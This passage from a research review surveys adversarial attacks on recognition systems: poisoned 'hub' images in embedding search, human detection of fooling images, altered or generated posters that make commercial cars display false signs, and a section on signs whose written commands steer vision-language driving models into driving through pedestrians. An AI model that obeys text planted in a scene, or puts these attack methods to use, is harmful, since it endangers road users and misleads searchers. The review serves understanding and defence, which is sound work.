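A car-parts seller's pictures have no reason to appear in searches for food, and would attract attention if they did. Zhang and colleagues therefore made hubs for particular topics. They grouped the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning. Hubs made for a single cluster came first in every search from that cluster and in 8.6 percent of other searches. Hubs for captions containing a particular word came first in 28.6 percent of the searches with that word, and almost never appeared in the top ten for other searches.

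The attacker had an advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the same captions that they used as searches. In a more realistic test, they made the hubs with descriptions of videos from another collection. Hubs for clusters then came first in 91.1 percent of the relevant MS COCO searches, and a hub for all topics came first in 35.8 percent of searches, down from 85.1 percent. An attacker can apparently guess quite well what people will type about one topic, but less well what they will type in general.

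#### Without access to the network

The attacker also needs to know the search system's network or have one like it. The researchers tested each of their four networks with hubs made using the other three. The hubs came first in about 76 percent of searches on ImageBind and on the OpenCLIP transformer. ImageBind uses that transformer's visual part, so in both cases the attacker had a network closely related to the target. On the other two networks, the hubs came first in at most 0.2 percent of searches.

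An attacker without a similar network could send the target altered pictures and keep the changes that helped. Hubs made this way came first in 0.7 to 5 percent of searches, after as many as 100,000 requests. Zhang and colleagues argue that needing a similar network is not much of an obstacle, because most services rely on a few published designs. This is plausible for a small shop that uses CLIP as published, but a company that trains its own network is much safer.

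The researchers tested one system without having its exact network. It was an image search application that Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings, offers developers as an example. The application uses its own variant of CLIP, and the researchers made their hubs with a public one. With the 200 bird pictures, a hub came first in 7.5 percent of searches and in the top five in 31.7 percent, compared with 0.5 and 2.5 percent for a random picture. The attack worked without full knowledge of the network, but the collection was very small and the application was not a customer's live service.

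### Remedies for hubs

Engineers already have ways to reduce natural hubs. Querybank normalisation keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any picture that is similar to many of them. In simplified form, if picture *g* has similarity *s*(*q*, *g*) to the user's query *q*, its new score is

*e*^(*β* *s*(*q*, *g*)) / Σᵢ *e*^(*β* *s*(*b*ᵢ, *g*)),

where *b*₁, *b*₂, … are the queries in the bank and *β* controls the strength of the correction.

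In an example with *β* = 20 and a bank of three queries, a hub for all topics has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to each query in the bank, so its new score is 1/3. The correct picture has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and to one similar query in the bank, and 0.01 to the other two. Its new score is about 0.995, so it ranks first.

Suppose the user searches for cars and the bank contains no query about cars. A hub made for that topic has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query but only 0.01 to the three queries in the bank, so its new score is about 666. A genuine picture of a car, with similarities of 0.31 and 0.01, gets about 134. The hub still comes first, because its similarity to the queries in the bank doesn't distinguish it from a genuine picture.

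In experiments on ImageBind, a hub for all topics came first in 85.1 percent of searches without the remedy and in none with it, though it still appeared in the top ten in 12.2 percent. With the remedy, hubs for clusters still came first in 95.3 percent of the relevant searches, and hubs for single words in 22.9 percent.

A bank of queries that covered every topic might catch more hubs, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that it could need millions or billions of queries. The system would also have to repeat the calculation whenever someone added a picture. If it did so only periodically, a new hub would work until the next update. With a faster version of the remedy, hubs for all topics again appeared in the top ten in 45.2 percent of searches.

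### What else decides the order

All these experiments ranked pictures by embeddings alone, or used services that may do so. A general web search engine also uses the words on a page, the links to it from other pages and the site's reputation, none of which are changed by a pattern in a picture.

Even JD's picture search may have used more than the picture. Zhou, Wang and colleagues noticed that it gave different scores, such as 0.5700 and 0.5521, to products whose photographs looked identical. They could not tell whether it also used the products' other photographs, their descriptions or something else.

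How much this limits an attacker depends on the competition. Suppose a search engine gives the picture a weight *w* and everything else a weight 1 − *w*. A genuine page about concerts scores 0.8 for its picture and 0.9 for the rest. An attacker's page about watches has a picture that scores a perfect 1 for "concert", but everything else about it scores 0.1. The attacker's page ranks higher only if

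*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) > 0.8*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*),

which requires *w* to be more than 0.8. A search engine that relied so heavily on pictures would be unusual, so the background pattern in the 2014 warning probably could not make a page about watches rank as a page about concerts.

But if two shops sell the same watch, their descriptions and reputations may be almost equal. If the attacker's page scores 0.88 for everything else instead of 0.1, it ranks higher when *w* exceeds about 0.09. An altered picture is therefore most useful to a seller whose product is already relevant to the search. It could also work in a photograph library or a shop's search-by-picture feature, where there may be little besides the picture to rank by. Many such collections accept uploads from users, so an attacker can easily add an altered picture.

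## Would people nearby notice?

A shopper has no reason to study an altered picture in a shop's search results. Nguyen and colleagues thought that bystanders might be just as unsuspecting when someone attacks a camera or a fingerprint reader, but they did not test this. An attack can escape notice in several ways.

A bystander may not perceive the pattern, for example because the change to a photograph is too faint to see. Or they may see it plainly but not know how the machine classifies it, since a person looking at a sheet of static can't tell that the system identifies it as the finance director. Or they may realise that something is odd and put it down to a faulty screen, a joke or a strange taste in clothes. The warning about cameras holds if people can't decipher the pattern or don't suspect an attack, even if they can see it. Only the example of the web page, whose visitors overlook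 a background pattern, depends on people not noticing the pattern itself.

### Guessing the machine's label

Most of the research tests whether people can work out how a machine labeled a fooling image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using images from five published collections. These included 48 of the patterned fooling images from 2014 and eight of the ones that look like TV static. In all but one experiment, the researchers told people that a machine had given surprising answers about the images and asked them to guess those answers.

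In the first experiment, people saw each patterned image with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from another image. The second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that the network had classified as a bagel. Two more experiments offered all 48 labels, and in one of these the researchers asked what each image was without mentioning a machine. For the static, people saw all eight images together and chose the one that best matched a label illustrated with five photographs.

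The other three experiments used altered versions of genuine digits or objects. The digits had some changed pixels, the photographs had a small patch of noise in one corner, and the computer models of objects such as oranges had a misleading surface texture.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people did better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) used the same data to calculate how often people chose the machine's label on average. The table shows both figures. Its last column corrects for guessing, as in the listening tests of garbled speech, using the formula (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is average agreement and *c* is the agreement expected from guessing. All figures are percentages.

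| Task | People better than chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing | Answer known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 | 48 |
| Patterned images, machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 | 23 |
| Patterned images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Patterned images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 8 |
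| Static, match one of eight images to a label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 19 |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 6 |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87 | 73.5 | 50 | 47 |
| Models of objects, two labels | 83 | 59.6 | 50 | 19 |

The first two columns of figures give very different impressions. With 48 labels, someone who agrees with the machine on only 2 of the 48 images counts as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who agreed on exactly one image as better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, by this measure, about 45 percent of blindfolded people would appear to agree with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with it on half or more of the images.

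People seem to have done well with two labels mainly by ruling out the wrong one. A golden blob might be a bagel but is unlikely to be a pinwheel. With 48 labels, several may fit the same blob, and the share of answers people knew fell from 48 percent to 8 percent for the same images. AlexNet had to choose from 1,000 labels.

### Choosing harder alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by showing people ten of the patterned images, each with the machine's label and three others. When the other three labels came at random from the list of 48, people chose the machine's label 49.8 percent of the time. When the researchers instead picked labels that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. For example, the alternatives for an image containing a fluorescent orange curve, which AlexNet labelled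 a volcano, were lighter, missile and table lamp.

The critics made the test hard on purpose by choosing confusing labels by eye. But the network could also choose any of those labels, and it still gave its own more than 99 percent confidence. People saw some of the features the network responded to, such as the colour and the curve, but to them those features fitted many objects.

The result also depends on which images people see. Nguyen and colleagues made several images for each label. When Dujmović and colleagues used the ones that other volunteers had judged most like the real object, people agreed with the network far more often than chance. With the ones judged least like it, people agreed less often than chance, although the network's confidence was the same for both sets. A few of the patterns, such as one labelled "chain-link fence", do look like the object.

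Static images also gave mixed results. People matched each of the eight static images from 2014 to its label more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone point out that very close inspection sometimes reveals a small object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static images for AlexNet and another network, using a standard gradient method, and asked people which of three images matched a label. Participants did no better than chance overall, and no single image was matched significantly more often than chance.

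Zhou and Firestone conjecture that if a pattern is visible to a physical sensor, works on many networks and fools a machine that recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do, people will tend to see a resemblance to whatever the machine reports. If they are right, people nearby might recognise what an attacker's pattern is meant to resemble when it is robust enough to fool a real camera. Dujmović and colleagues tested part of this with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. People still did well with random alternatives and slightly worse than chance with confusing ones, so working on many networks did not make the images easier to decipher. The team did not test whether the images would still fool the networks when photographed.

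Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily guess the machine's label for a pattern without some idea of the possible labels. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. "Unrecognisable" is therefore too strong for some of the 2014 patterns, but fair for most of them when viewers have not been given any suggested labels.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a guard at a gate has no list of answers to choose from. The participants knew that the images had fooled a machine, or at least that they had to find an object in them, whereas a guard has to notice that there is something to decipher. The images also all imitate objects or digits. None of the experiments used a pattern that a face matcher accepts as a particular person, so they don't show whether a colleague of that person would see a likeness.

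### Odd, but not necessarily suspicious

The guard does not need to decipher the pattern, because someone holding a sheet of static up to a camera looks odd whether or not the static resembles anybody. Patterns that look less like a face seem even stranger when held up in place of one.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a way to distort small photographs heavily while keeping a network's correct label unchanged. Five volunteers viewed the photographs and could choose a label or "cannot tell". They recognised 85 percent of the undistorted photographs but only 8 or 9 percent at the two strongest levels of distortion, where they chose "cannot tell" 78 and 83 percent of the time. The network still labelled every picture correctly, with almost complete confidence.

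With five people and at most 23 answers at each of those levels, the exact percentages are very uncertain. Random noise of the same strength also left the photographs almost unrecognisable. But the difference from the earlier experiments matters, because people who have no idea what they are looking at must guess when a test requires an answer. At a gate, that uncertainty might be reason enough to stop someone.

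Whether a fooling pattern arouses suspicion depends on the surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of their patterned images in a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. Visitors could look at the patterns as long as they liked and had no reason to think of computer security. Such a pattern would seem equally innocent on a poster, a bag or a shirt. But holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera would look suspicious whatever was printed on it.

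People can also notice a sound without understanding its purpose. In listening tests of hidden commands, most people did not recognize a garbled phrase as speech, but they still heard a noise. A bank employee who heard such a noise on the line might not guess why it was there, but would probably ask the caller to repeat themselves.

### Changes too faint to see

People may miss an adversarial perturbation altogether. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8. People almost always missed the weakest alterations. They caught the alterations more than half the time when the limit was 4, and more than 80 percent of the time when it was 8.

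These people had several advantages over someone who isn't expecting an attack. They knew what to look for, they had seen examples, and four out of five pictures were altered. They could also compare versions of the same picture, because each of the ten bird photographs in a test appeared in five versions.

Another test found much lower rates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants looked through 50 pictures, half of them altered. They identified 42 percent of the altered pictures when the limit on the change was 16, and 27.4 percent when it was 8. They also misjudged more of the unaltered pictures at the lower limit, so they seem to have struggled to tell the two apart.

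The limit alone evidently doesn't determine how visible a change is. In another test in the same paper, ten people looked at 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four methods with the same limit of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84 percent of the pictures made by one method but about 30 percent of those made by two others.

A change can influence people even when they dismiss it as noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph often showed something else, but one version had been faintly altered to push a network's answer towards "cat". In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants could take as long as they liked, and they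 chose the version altered towards the named category 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The limit on the change ranged from 2 to 16, and stronger changes had more effect.

The bias is real but of little use for fooling a guard. People did not mistake an elephant for a clock, as a network can. The bias appeared when neither answer conflicted with what the photograph plainly showed, and even then people's choices were close to random.

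Faint changes are also least useful where a guard is present. The printing errors that Sharif and colleagues measured were on average far larger than the changes people often noticed in the bird photographs, so a printed alteration has to be bolder than those changes. An attacker who can submit a picture as a file avoids printing errors, but usually nobody is watching in that situation.

### Who is there to notice

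The bystander's value as a safeguard depends at least as much on the setting as on the pattern.

| Setting | Who might notice | A meaningless pattern | A realistic sample or disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen phone | nobody | no risk to the thief | no advantage over a pattern |
| Remote login | nobody, unless staff review the pictures | obvious to a reviewer | may satisfy a reviewer who only checks for a face |
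| Staffed gate | a guard a few metres away | conspicuous if someone holds it up | glasses attract little attention, a face on a screen attracts a lot |
| Watched camera feed | one person, perhaps with several screens | obvious if they look at that moment | hard to spot from a distance |
| Web page | visitors with nothing to protect | looks like decoration or a broken picture | looks like an ordinary picture |

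A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold up static, a photograph or anything else to the camera. The 2014 warning's concern about bystanders doesn't apply here, and only the phone's own safeguards matter. Even with people nearby, a fingerprint attack would be hard to see, because a finger covers the reader and whatever is stuck to it.

At a staffed gate, repeated attempts give the guard more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt would match with probability *p*, and the guard stops the attacker during any attempt with probability *d*. The attacker carries on after a failure only if the guard hasn't stepped in, which has probability *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The chance of getting in within *k* attempts is then

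*p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*^*k*)/(1 − *r*).

With *p* at 1 percent and five attempts, the chance of success is 4.9 percent if nobody is watching. It falls to 1.9 percent with a guard who stops three attempts in ten, and to about 0.1 percent with one who stops nine in ten. These guard rates are assumptions, since none of the experiments measured how often a real guard would react. But by this calculation, even an inattentive guard is a serious obstacle to an attacker who must try several master samples. The same guard matters much less if the attacker needs only one attempt, lowering the chance of success by 30 percent.

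Someone monitoring a camera feed may miss the moment when a fooling pattern appears. If a door opens automatically for employees, a successful impersonation raises no alarm, so nothing prompts that person to check the picture. A false match on a watchlist camera does alert an operator, who would easily notice a patch of static.

Visitors to a web page are the least likely to report an attack. Decorative backgrounds are common, and a visitor who sees something strange can't tell that it affects the page's place in search results. The person searching may see a wrong result, such as a watch among pictures of bicycles, but irrelevant results are common even without an attack. The warning about image search is therefore plausible as far as human detection is concerned.

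### When the attack looks normal

The 2014 warning named white noise as the attack bystanders might miss, but realistic attacks are harder to notice in front of a camera. Patterned glasses don't look odd to a guard, who can detect the impersonation only by knowing the employee whose name appears on the screen. That is likely in an office of 20 people but not in one of 2,000.

Artificial samples weaken the safeguard differently. A master face held up on a tablet is as conspicuous as any photograph, and the sheet of glass in the reflection attack would attract attention at a gate. But a reviewer who checks pictures from a remote login will see a plausible face, and would have to compare it with the customer's enrolled picture to catch the attack. That could work well, since some master faces that look like white men matched women, which a reviewer would easily notice, but a reviewer who relied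 on the matcher for the comparison would approve the login.

A master voice is even harder to notice because it sounds like an ordinary stranger. Bank employees talk to strangers all day, and they have nothing to compare the voice with unless they can play an earlier recording of the customer.

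## Can a false sign or object deceive a driverless car?

A roadside picture that looks to people like a company logo or street art could make a driverless car's software report a stop sign. Researchers call this an appearing attack. In a hiding attack, the software misses a sign or object that is there. The largest test on commercial cars measured hiding attacks, which do not produce false positives.

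### Logos and blank signs

The attack nearest to a fooling pattern comes from Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*. They started with company logos and blank coloured discs rather than traffic signs. Other researchers had altered real signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), for example, black and white stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

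The recognition software worked in two steps. A detector located circles in each video frame and cut them out, and a neural network then sorted each cut-out into one of 43 types of traffic sign. The network had learned from about 39,000 pictures, all of signs. Like the digit classifiers of 2014, it had no "none of these" category, so it also classified a hubcap or a shop logo as some kind of sign.

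The software guarded against such mistakes by discarding answers with low confidence. In an example from *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a short account of the same work, the network classified an unaltered logo as a "bicycles crossing" sign with 59 percent confidence, so the software rejected the answer. After the logo was slightly altered, the network classified it as a stop sign with 100 percent confidence.

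A system could also ignore objects whose label keeps changing as the car approaches, as the labels of ordinary logos do. This check might be necessary because the network was highly confident about even unaltered blank discs, though the label it gave them depended on the angle and the light. But the search for an altered logo or disc, like the one for patterned glasses, tests patterns in many simulated views, so the finished pattern passes both checks.

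The researchers printed posters about 76 centimetres wide, fixed them to a pole and drove towards them at 16 kilometres an hour with a camera behind the windscreen. The table shows the share of frames in which the network classified the poster as the intended sign, counting only frames in which the detector found the poster.

| Poster | Network used in the search (%) | Another network, best poster only (%) |
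|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic sign | 92.82 | 96.68 |
| Altered logo | 52.50 | 32.73 |
| Pattern on a blank sign | 96.51 | 97.71 |

The middle column averages the results for two posters of each kind, which the researchers chose because they did well in simulations. This selection matters even more for the last column, because only 3.33 percent of all the patterns for blank signs fooled the second network when the researchers gave them to it as image files, although both networks had learned from the same pictures. An attacker who couldn't test posters on the target would not know which ones to print.

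Retraining the network on altered traffic signs protected it less against altered logos than against altered signs. In tests using image files, attacks with altered signs succeeded 2.53 percent of the time after retraining, down from 54.34 percent, but attacks with altered logos still succeeded 11.42 percent of the time.

Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs that show different pictures from different angles, using a sheet of ridged lenses like those on some postcards. A driver might see a speed limit while the camera, mounted at another height, records a no-overtaking sign. A person at the camera's position would read the sign the same way the network classifies it, so this isn't a fooling pattern. It would be hard to use on a road because the lenses needed at least 12.5 degrees between the two lines of sight, and a camera 30 centimetres from the driver's eyes reaches that angle only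 within about 1.4 metres of the sign. The researchers tested it indoors, from 1.9 metres away, by moving a phone camera up and down by as much as a metre.

### Hiding real signs from commercial cars

All these tests used the researchers' own software, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four recent cars from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They tested only hiding attacks, putting printed patches on genuine stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and checking whether each car still displayed the sign to its driver.

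The researchers recreated three attacks and prepared each on two public networks, since carmakers don't publish theirs. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one kind each, which made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. They ran each combination three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two it succeeded every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the papers that had introduced the attacks. Both successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition. One of them had fooled unfamiliar networks only 18.9 percent of the time in the original research, while the attack with the highest success rate there, 89.8 percent, fooled none of the cars. An attack's success on research networks is apparently a poor predictor of which cars it will fool.

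Three runs are too few to rule out a modest success rate for any one combination, because an attack that worked one time in five would fail all three about half the time. Together, though, the failed combinations make up 84 runs without a success. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate includes every car sold by the brands they tested, and they tested only one model from each.

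### A sign the car remembers

The failures may occur partly because the cars store signs they have detected. Wang and colleagues showed a genuine sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as though the sign were still there. They kept a stop sign in memory until they had passed its position, and displayed a speed limit when they reached the sign's position. The fourth car did not retain signs in this way. Ordinary object-tracking software typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

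This memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose a car has *n* separate moments in which it could detect a sign as it approaches. As a simplification, suppose also that an attack succeeds at each moment with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. Its chance of success is

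*p*^*n*.

An appearing attack has to succeed only once, after which the car remembers a sign that doesn't exist. Its chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success at each moment | Moments | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 10% | 10 | almost 0 | 65% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 99.999% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | almost 100% |

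In practice, outcomes at different moments are correlated, because a poster that fools the camera from 20 metres will probably fool it from 18 metres too. If every moment had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed with probability *p*. With *p* at 50 percent and ten moments, the true success rate should therefore lie between 0.1 and 50 percent for a hiding attack, and between 50 and 99.9 percent for an appearing attack. Causing a false positive is the easier attack wherever a particular car falls in those ranges.

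The number of moments depends on the distance *D* from which the car can detect the sign, its speed *V* and the time *T* it needs to commit a sign to memory:

*n* = *D* / (*V* × *T*).

In the tests, one second was always enough for the three cars with a memory. If *D* is 30 metres and *T* is half a second, a car has four or five moments at 48 kilometres an hour but 27 at 8 kilometres an hour. Wang and colleagues drove at 8 kilometres an hour, on the roof of a car park, for safety. The low speed made hiding a sign harder than it would be on most roads, so the 6.67 percent may be too low for normal driving.

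They also applied a more detailed version of these formulas, with a separate success rate for each range of distances, to an earlier method that can either hide a stop sign or make one appear. On networks unfamiliar to the attacker, they calculated a success rate of 12.4 percent for hiding a sign and 64.2 percent for making one appear. On the network the attack was designed for, the rates were 45.1 and 87.6 percent, even though in individual frames the hiding attack had worked about three times as often as the other. These rates were calculated from outdoor pictures of printed signs and a model of the car's memory, not measured on cars.

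### False signs on commercial cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured appearing attacks on cars. The researchers drove two commercial models past printed posters, placed either ahead of the car or to one side, and watched the dashboard. The posters were meant to make it show a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a warning of children crossing. Over ten runs for each arrangement, the false sign appeared 97 percent of the time. The researchers cleared the car's memory between runs so that a success in one run could not be counted again in the next.

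This result can't be compared directly with the 6.67 percent for hiding attacks, because the cars, signs and methods all differed, but it is consistent with the formulas. It covers two cars and two kinds of sign on a sunny afternoon. Other cars may respond differently, since results varied widely between cars in the earlier test.

The posters came from a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. As with the master prints and master faces, a search steered the program towards pictures that the recognition software accepts. The researchers also steered it away from the features people use to identify a sign. One poster kept much of the look of a stop sign but had a ghost in place of the word.

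People and software rely to different degrees on features of a stop sign such as its word and shape. When the researchers left the word off, 100 volunteers recognised the sign only 19 percent of the time, while the software reported a stop sign in 82 percent of pictures. When the sign lacked its usual shape, the volunteers' rate was higher, at 35 percent, and the software's was lower, at 62 percent.

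In another test, 121 people looked at pictures and said whether each contained a real sign. They said yes for 90 percent of real signs and 21 percent of the new posters. Only 41 percent thought the posters were likely to appear in daily life, which suggests that many people who didn't see a sign probably still found the picture odd.

The posters are less abstract than the fooling patterns of 2014, which may be why they work on unfamiliar systems. Ma and colleagues compared the posters with an older attack that adjusts a picture pixel by pixel. In a simulation with eight detection networks, the older attack fooled the network it was made for 98.6 percent of the time but none of the others more than 20.4 percent. The posters fooled every network at least 42 percent of the time, and 82.7 percent of the time on average. All of these networks have to learn that a stop sign is red and has eight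 sides.

The researchers used a simulator to test how a car would drive, which the dashboard test doesn't show. The simulated car stopped for the new poster in all ten runs and never stopped for the earlier posters. They attribute the difference to distance, because the software didn't recognise one of the earlier posters until the car was about 15 metres away. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes fairly hard, at 6 metres per second squared. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign in the car's memory, but it has to happen early to make the car stop.

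### Phantoms on roads and screens

A false sign or object can be projected onto the road or shown on a roadside screen, as well as printed on paper. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, call the projected and on-screen images phantoms. They reported that a Tesla under Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a stop sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard.

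People would recognise a phantom pedestrian or stop sign if they saw it, so phantoms are more like a photograph held up to a face recognition camera than a fooling pattern. Bystanders may miss the attack because it lasts a fraction of a second.

The memory that Wang and colleagues found could make a phantom sign shown only briefly more effective. A car with such a memory would presumably retain the phantom as it does a genuine sign, though the researchers did not test this.

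Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that attacks using projectors and other lights are hard to carry out on a large scale because they need expensive equipment and the right lighting. They also note that these attacks leave no trace, whereas a poster or patch has to stay in place and may attract attention.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles rely on a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and responds in text. The model might describe the scene, generate a written instruction for the vehicle, and pass it to the controls. An attacker can try to influence that instruction by writing the one they want on a sign.

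*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research driving system, using the model GPT-4o. In one scene, an attacker held up a sign with the word "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing the road. The system correctly decided to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system decided to drive on.

They then searched for wordings, colours and positions that would work across many pictures of a scene. The highest success rates were 81.8 percent on DriveLM and at least 87 percent on a real robotic vehicle. The attacker could question the model beforehand and knew its standing instructions. The tests used research systems, not cars on sale.

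These signs are not fooling patterns, because anyone can read them. A bystander might take one for a joke or a protest and not realise that it could steer a vehicle. The software mistakenly treats writing in the scene as an instruction. But changing only the colour made the difference in the crossing scene, so the meaning of the words can't be the whole explanation.

A designer can't tell the model to ignore all signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) explains that a driving system has to obey traffic lights and road signs, so it needs to distinguish genuine ones from those an attacker has added. A sign's appearance may not show which it is, since a handwritten sign at a roadworks may be a legitimate order and a professionally printed one may be a trick.

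Attacks on these models can also use patterns without words. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes visual noise designed to make a driving model misinterpret a scene or drive dangerously. An attacker might deliver it through a printed patch, a device attached to the camera or a hacked computer. The attack is mostly meant to cause any wrong answer, so a poster that makes a system detect a chosen sign is closer to a fooling pattern.

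### What the rest of the car can correct

The harm from a false sign depends on what the car does with it. If the car only displays the speed limit, a driver who sees 5 km/h on a motorway can ignore the error. Ma and colleagues warn that if the car slows down by itself, a driver behind may run into it.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, one second apart, and the one in front suddenly brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car will hit the first while going 9 metres per second (about 32 kilometres an hour) faster. A false sign can also do harm by showing a higher speed limit, which could make a car speed up on, for example, a street where children cross.

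Other parts of the car may catch the error. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. A map can record where the permanent signs are, and the planning software, which decides how the car should move, can check whether a sign's instruction makes sense. The table lists what each could do in principle.

| Check | False signs and objects it could catch | What it would probably miss |
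|---|---|---|
| Lidar or radar | a pedestrian or car projected onto the road | a printed poster, which is a solid flat object like a real sign |
| Map | a permanent-looking sign where none should be | a false temporary sign, since genuine ones are not on the map either |
| Planning | a 5 km/h limit on a motorway | a stop sign at a junction |
| Human driver | anything they can see is wrong | sudden braking, until it has begun |

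Only the camera can read a sign, as Sitawarin and colleagues note, but the other sensors may show that the sign doesn't fit its surroundings. They left open whether an attacker could fool several sensors at once. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists lidar and the software that works out the car's position among the systems that altered inputs can mislead. But an attacker would have to make the false readings agree, which is harder than printing a poster to fool the camera alone.

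Many cars on sale may not make such comparisons when they read signs. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sign-reading cameras at 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. For 12 of those, the websites and manuals mention only the camera as a source, though a manual might leave out other sources. The researchers' tests provide stronger evidence. They put up genuine signs on the roof of a car park, where no map would show them, and all four cars they tested displayed the signs, so none needed a map to confirm what its camera saw.

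These are driver assistance systems, and the driver remains responsible for the car. A robotaxi usually carries lidar and radar and follows a detailed map, so it should be better at rejecting a projected pedestrian or an unexpected stop sign. But it has no driver to overrule a false sign, so it may be more likely to act on a poster that gets past those checks. None of the road tests described here used a robotaxi, so they show only that a false sign can deceive a commercial car that still needs a driver.

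## Have such patterns been used in real attacks?

There seems to be no public record of a criminal using an optimised pattern against a deployed recognition system. An optimised pattern is an input an attacker finds by searching for one that a network misreads, such as a fooling pattern, an adversarial perturbation or a master face. Criminals do defeat face checks, but in the documented cases they used pictures or videos of real people.

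Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether anyone outside research uses such searches. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report checking the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and finding no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. The database covers AI of every kind, so the result applies to cars and search engines as well as biometric systems. Their final answer on whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, still cites them for the lack of evidence.

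### A $77 million "adversarial attack"

One large crime looks like an exception. Two people in China got past the face check of Shanghai's tax system and used a shell company to send invoices to supposed clients through the system. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, they started in 2018 and collected $77 million. AVID lists the case under "Adversarial Example". MITRE (2023), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, also calls it an "adversarial attack".

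The ATLAS entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, describes an injection attack. The attackers generated a video to impersonate the victim and fed it to the face check through a virtual camera, software that passes off a file as a live picture. Nothing in the entry suggests that they searched for a fooling pattern, so "adversarial" seems to mean only "hostile" here. Despite that label, the case is not evidence for the 2014 warning.

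ATLAS also contains authorised tests, one of which comes closer to the warning. MITRE's own AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service to try to make it return a chosen wrong answer. The team also used ordinary hacking techniques, such as finding valid accounts, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, which lists the attack as an exercise. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice and that it is unclear anyone else would want to repeat.

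### What criminals do instead

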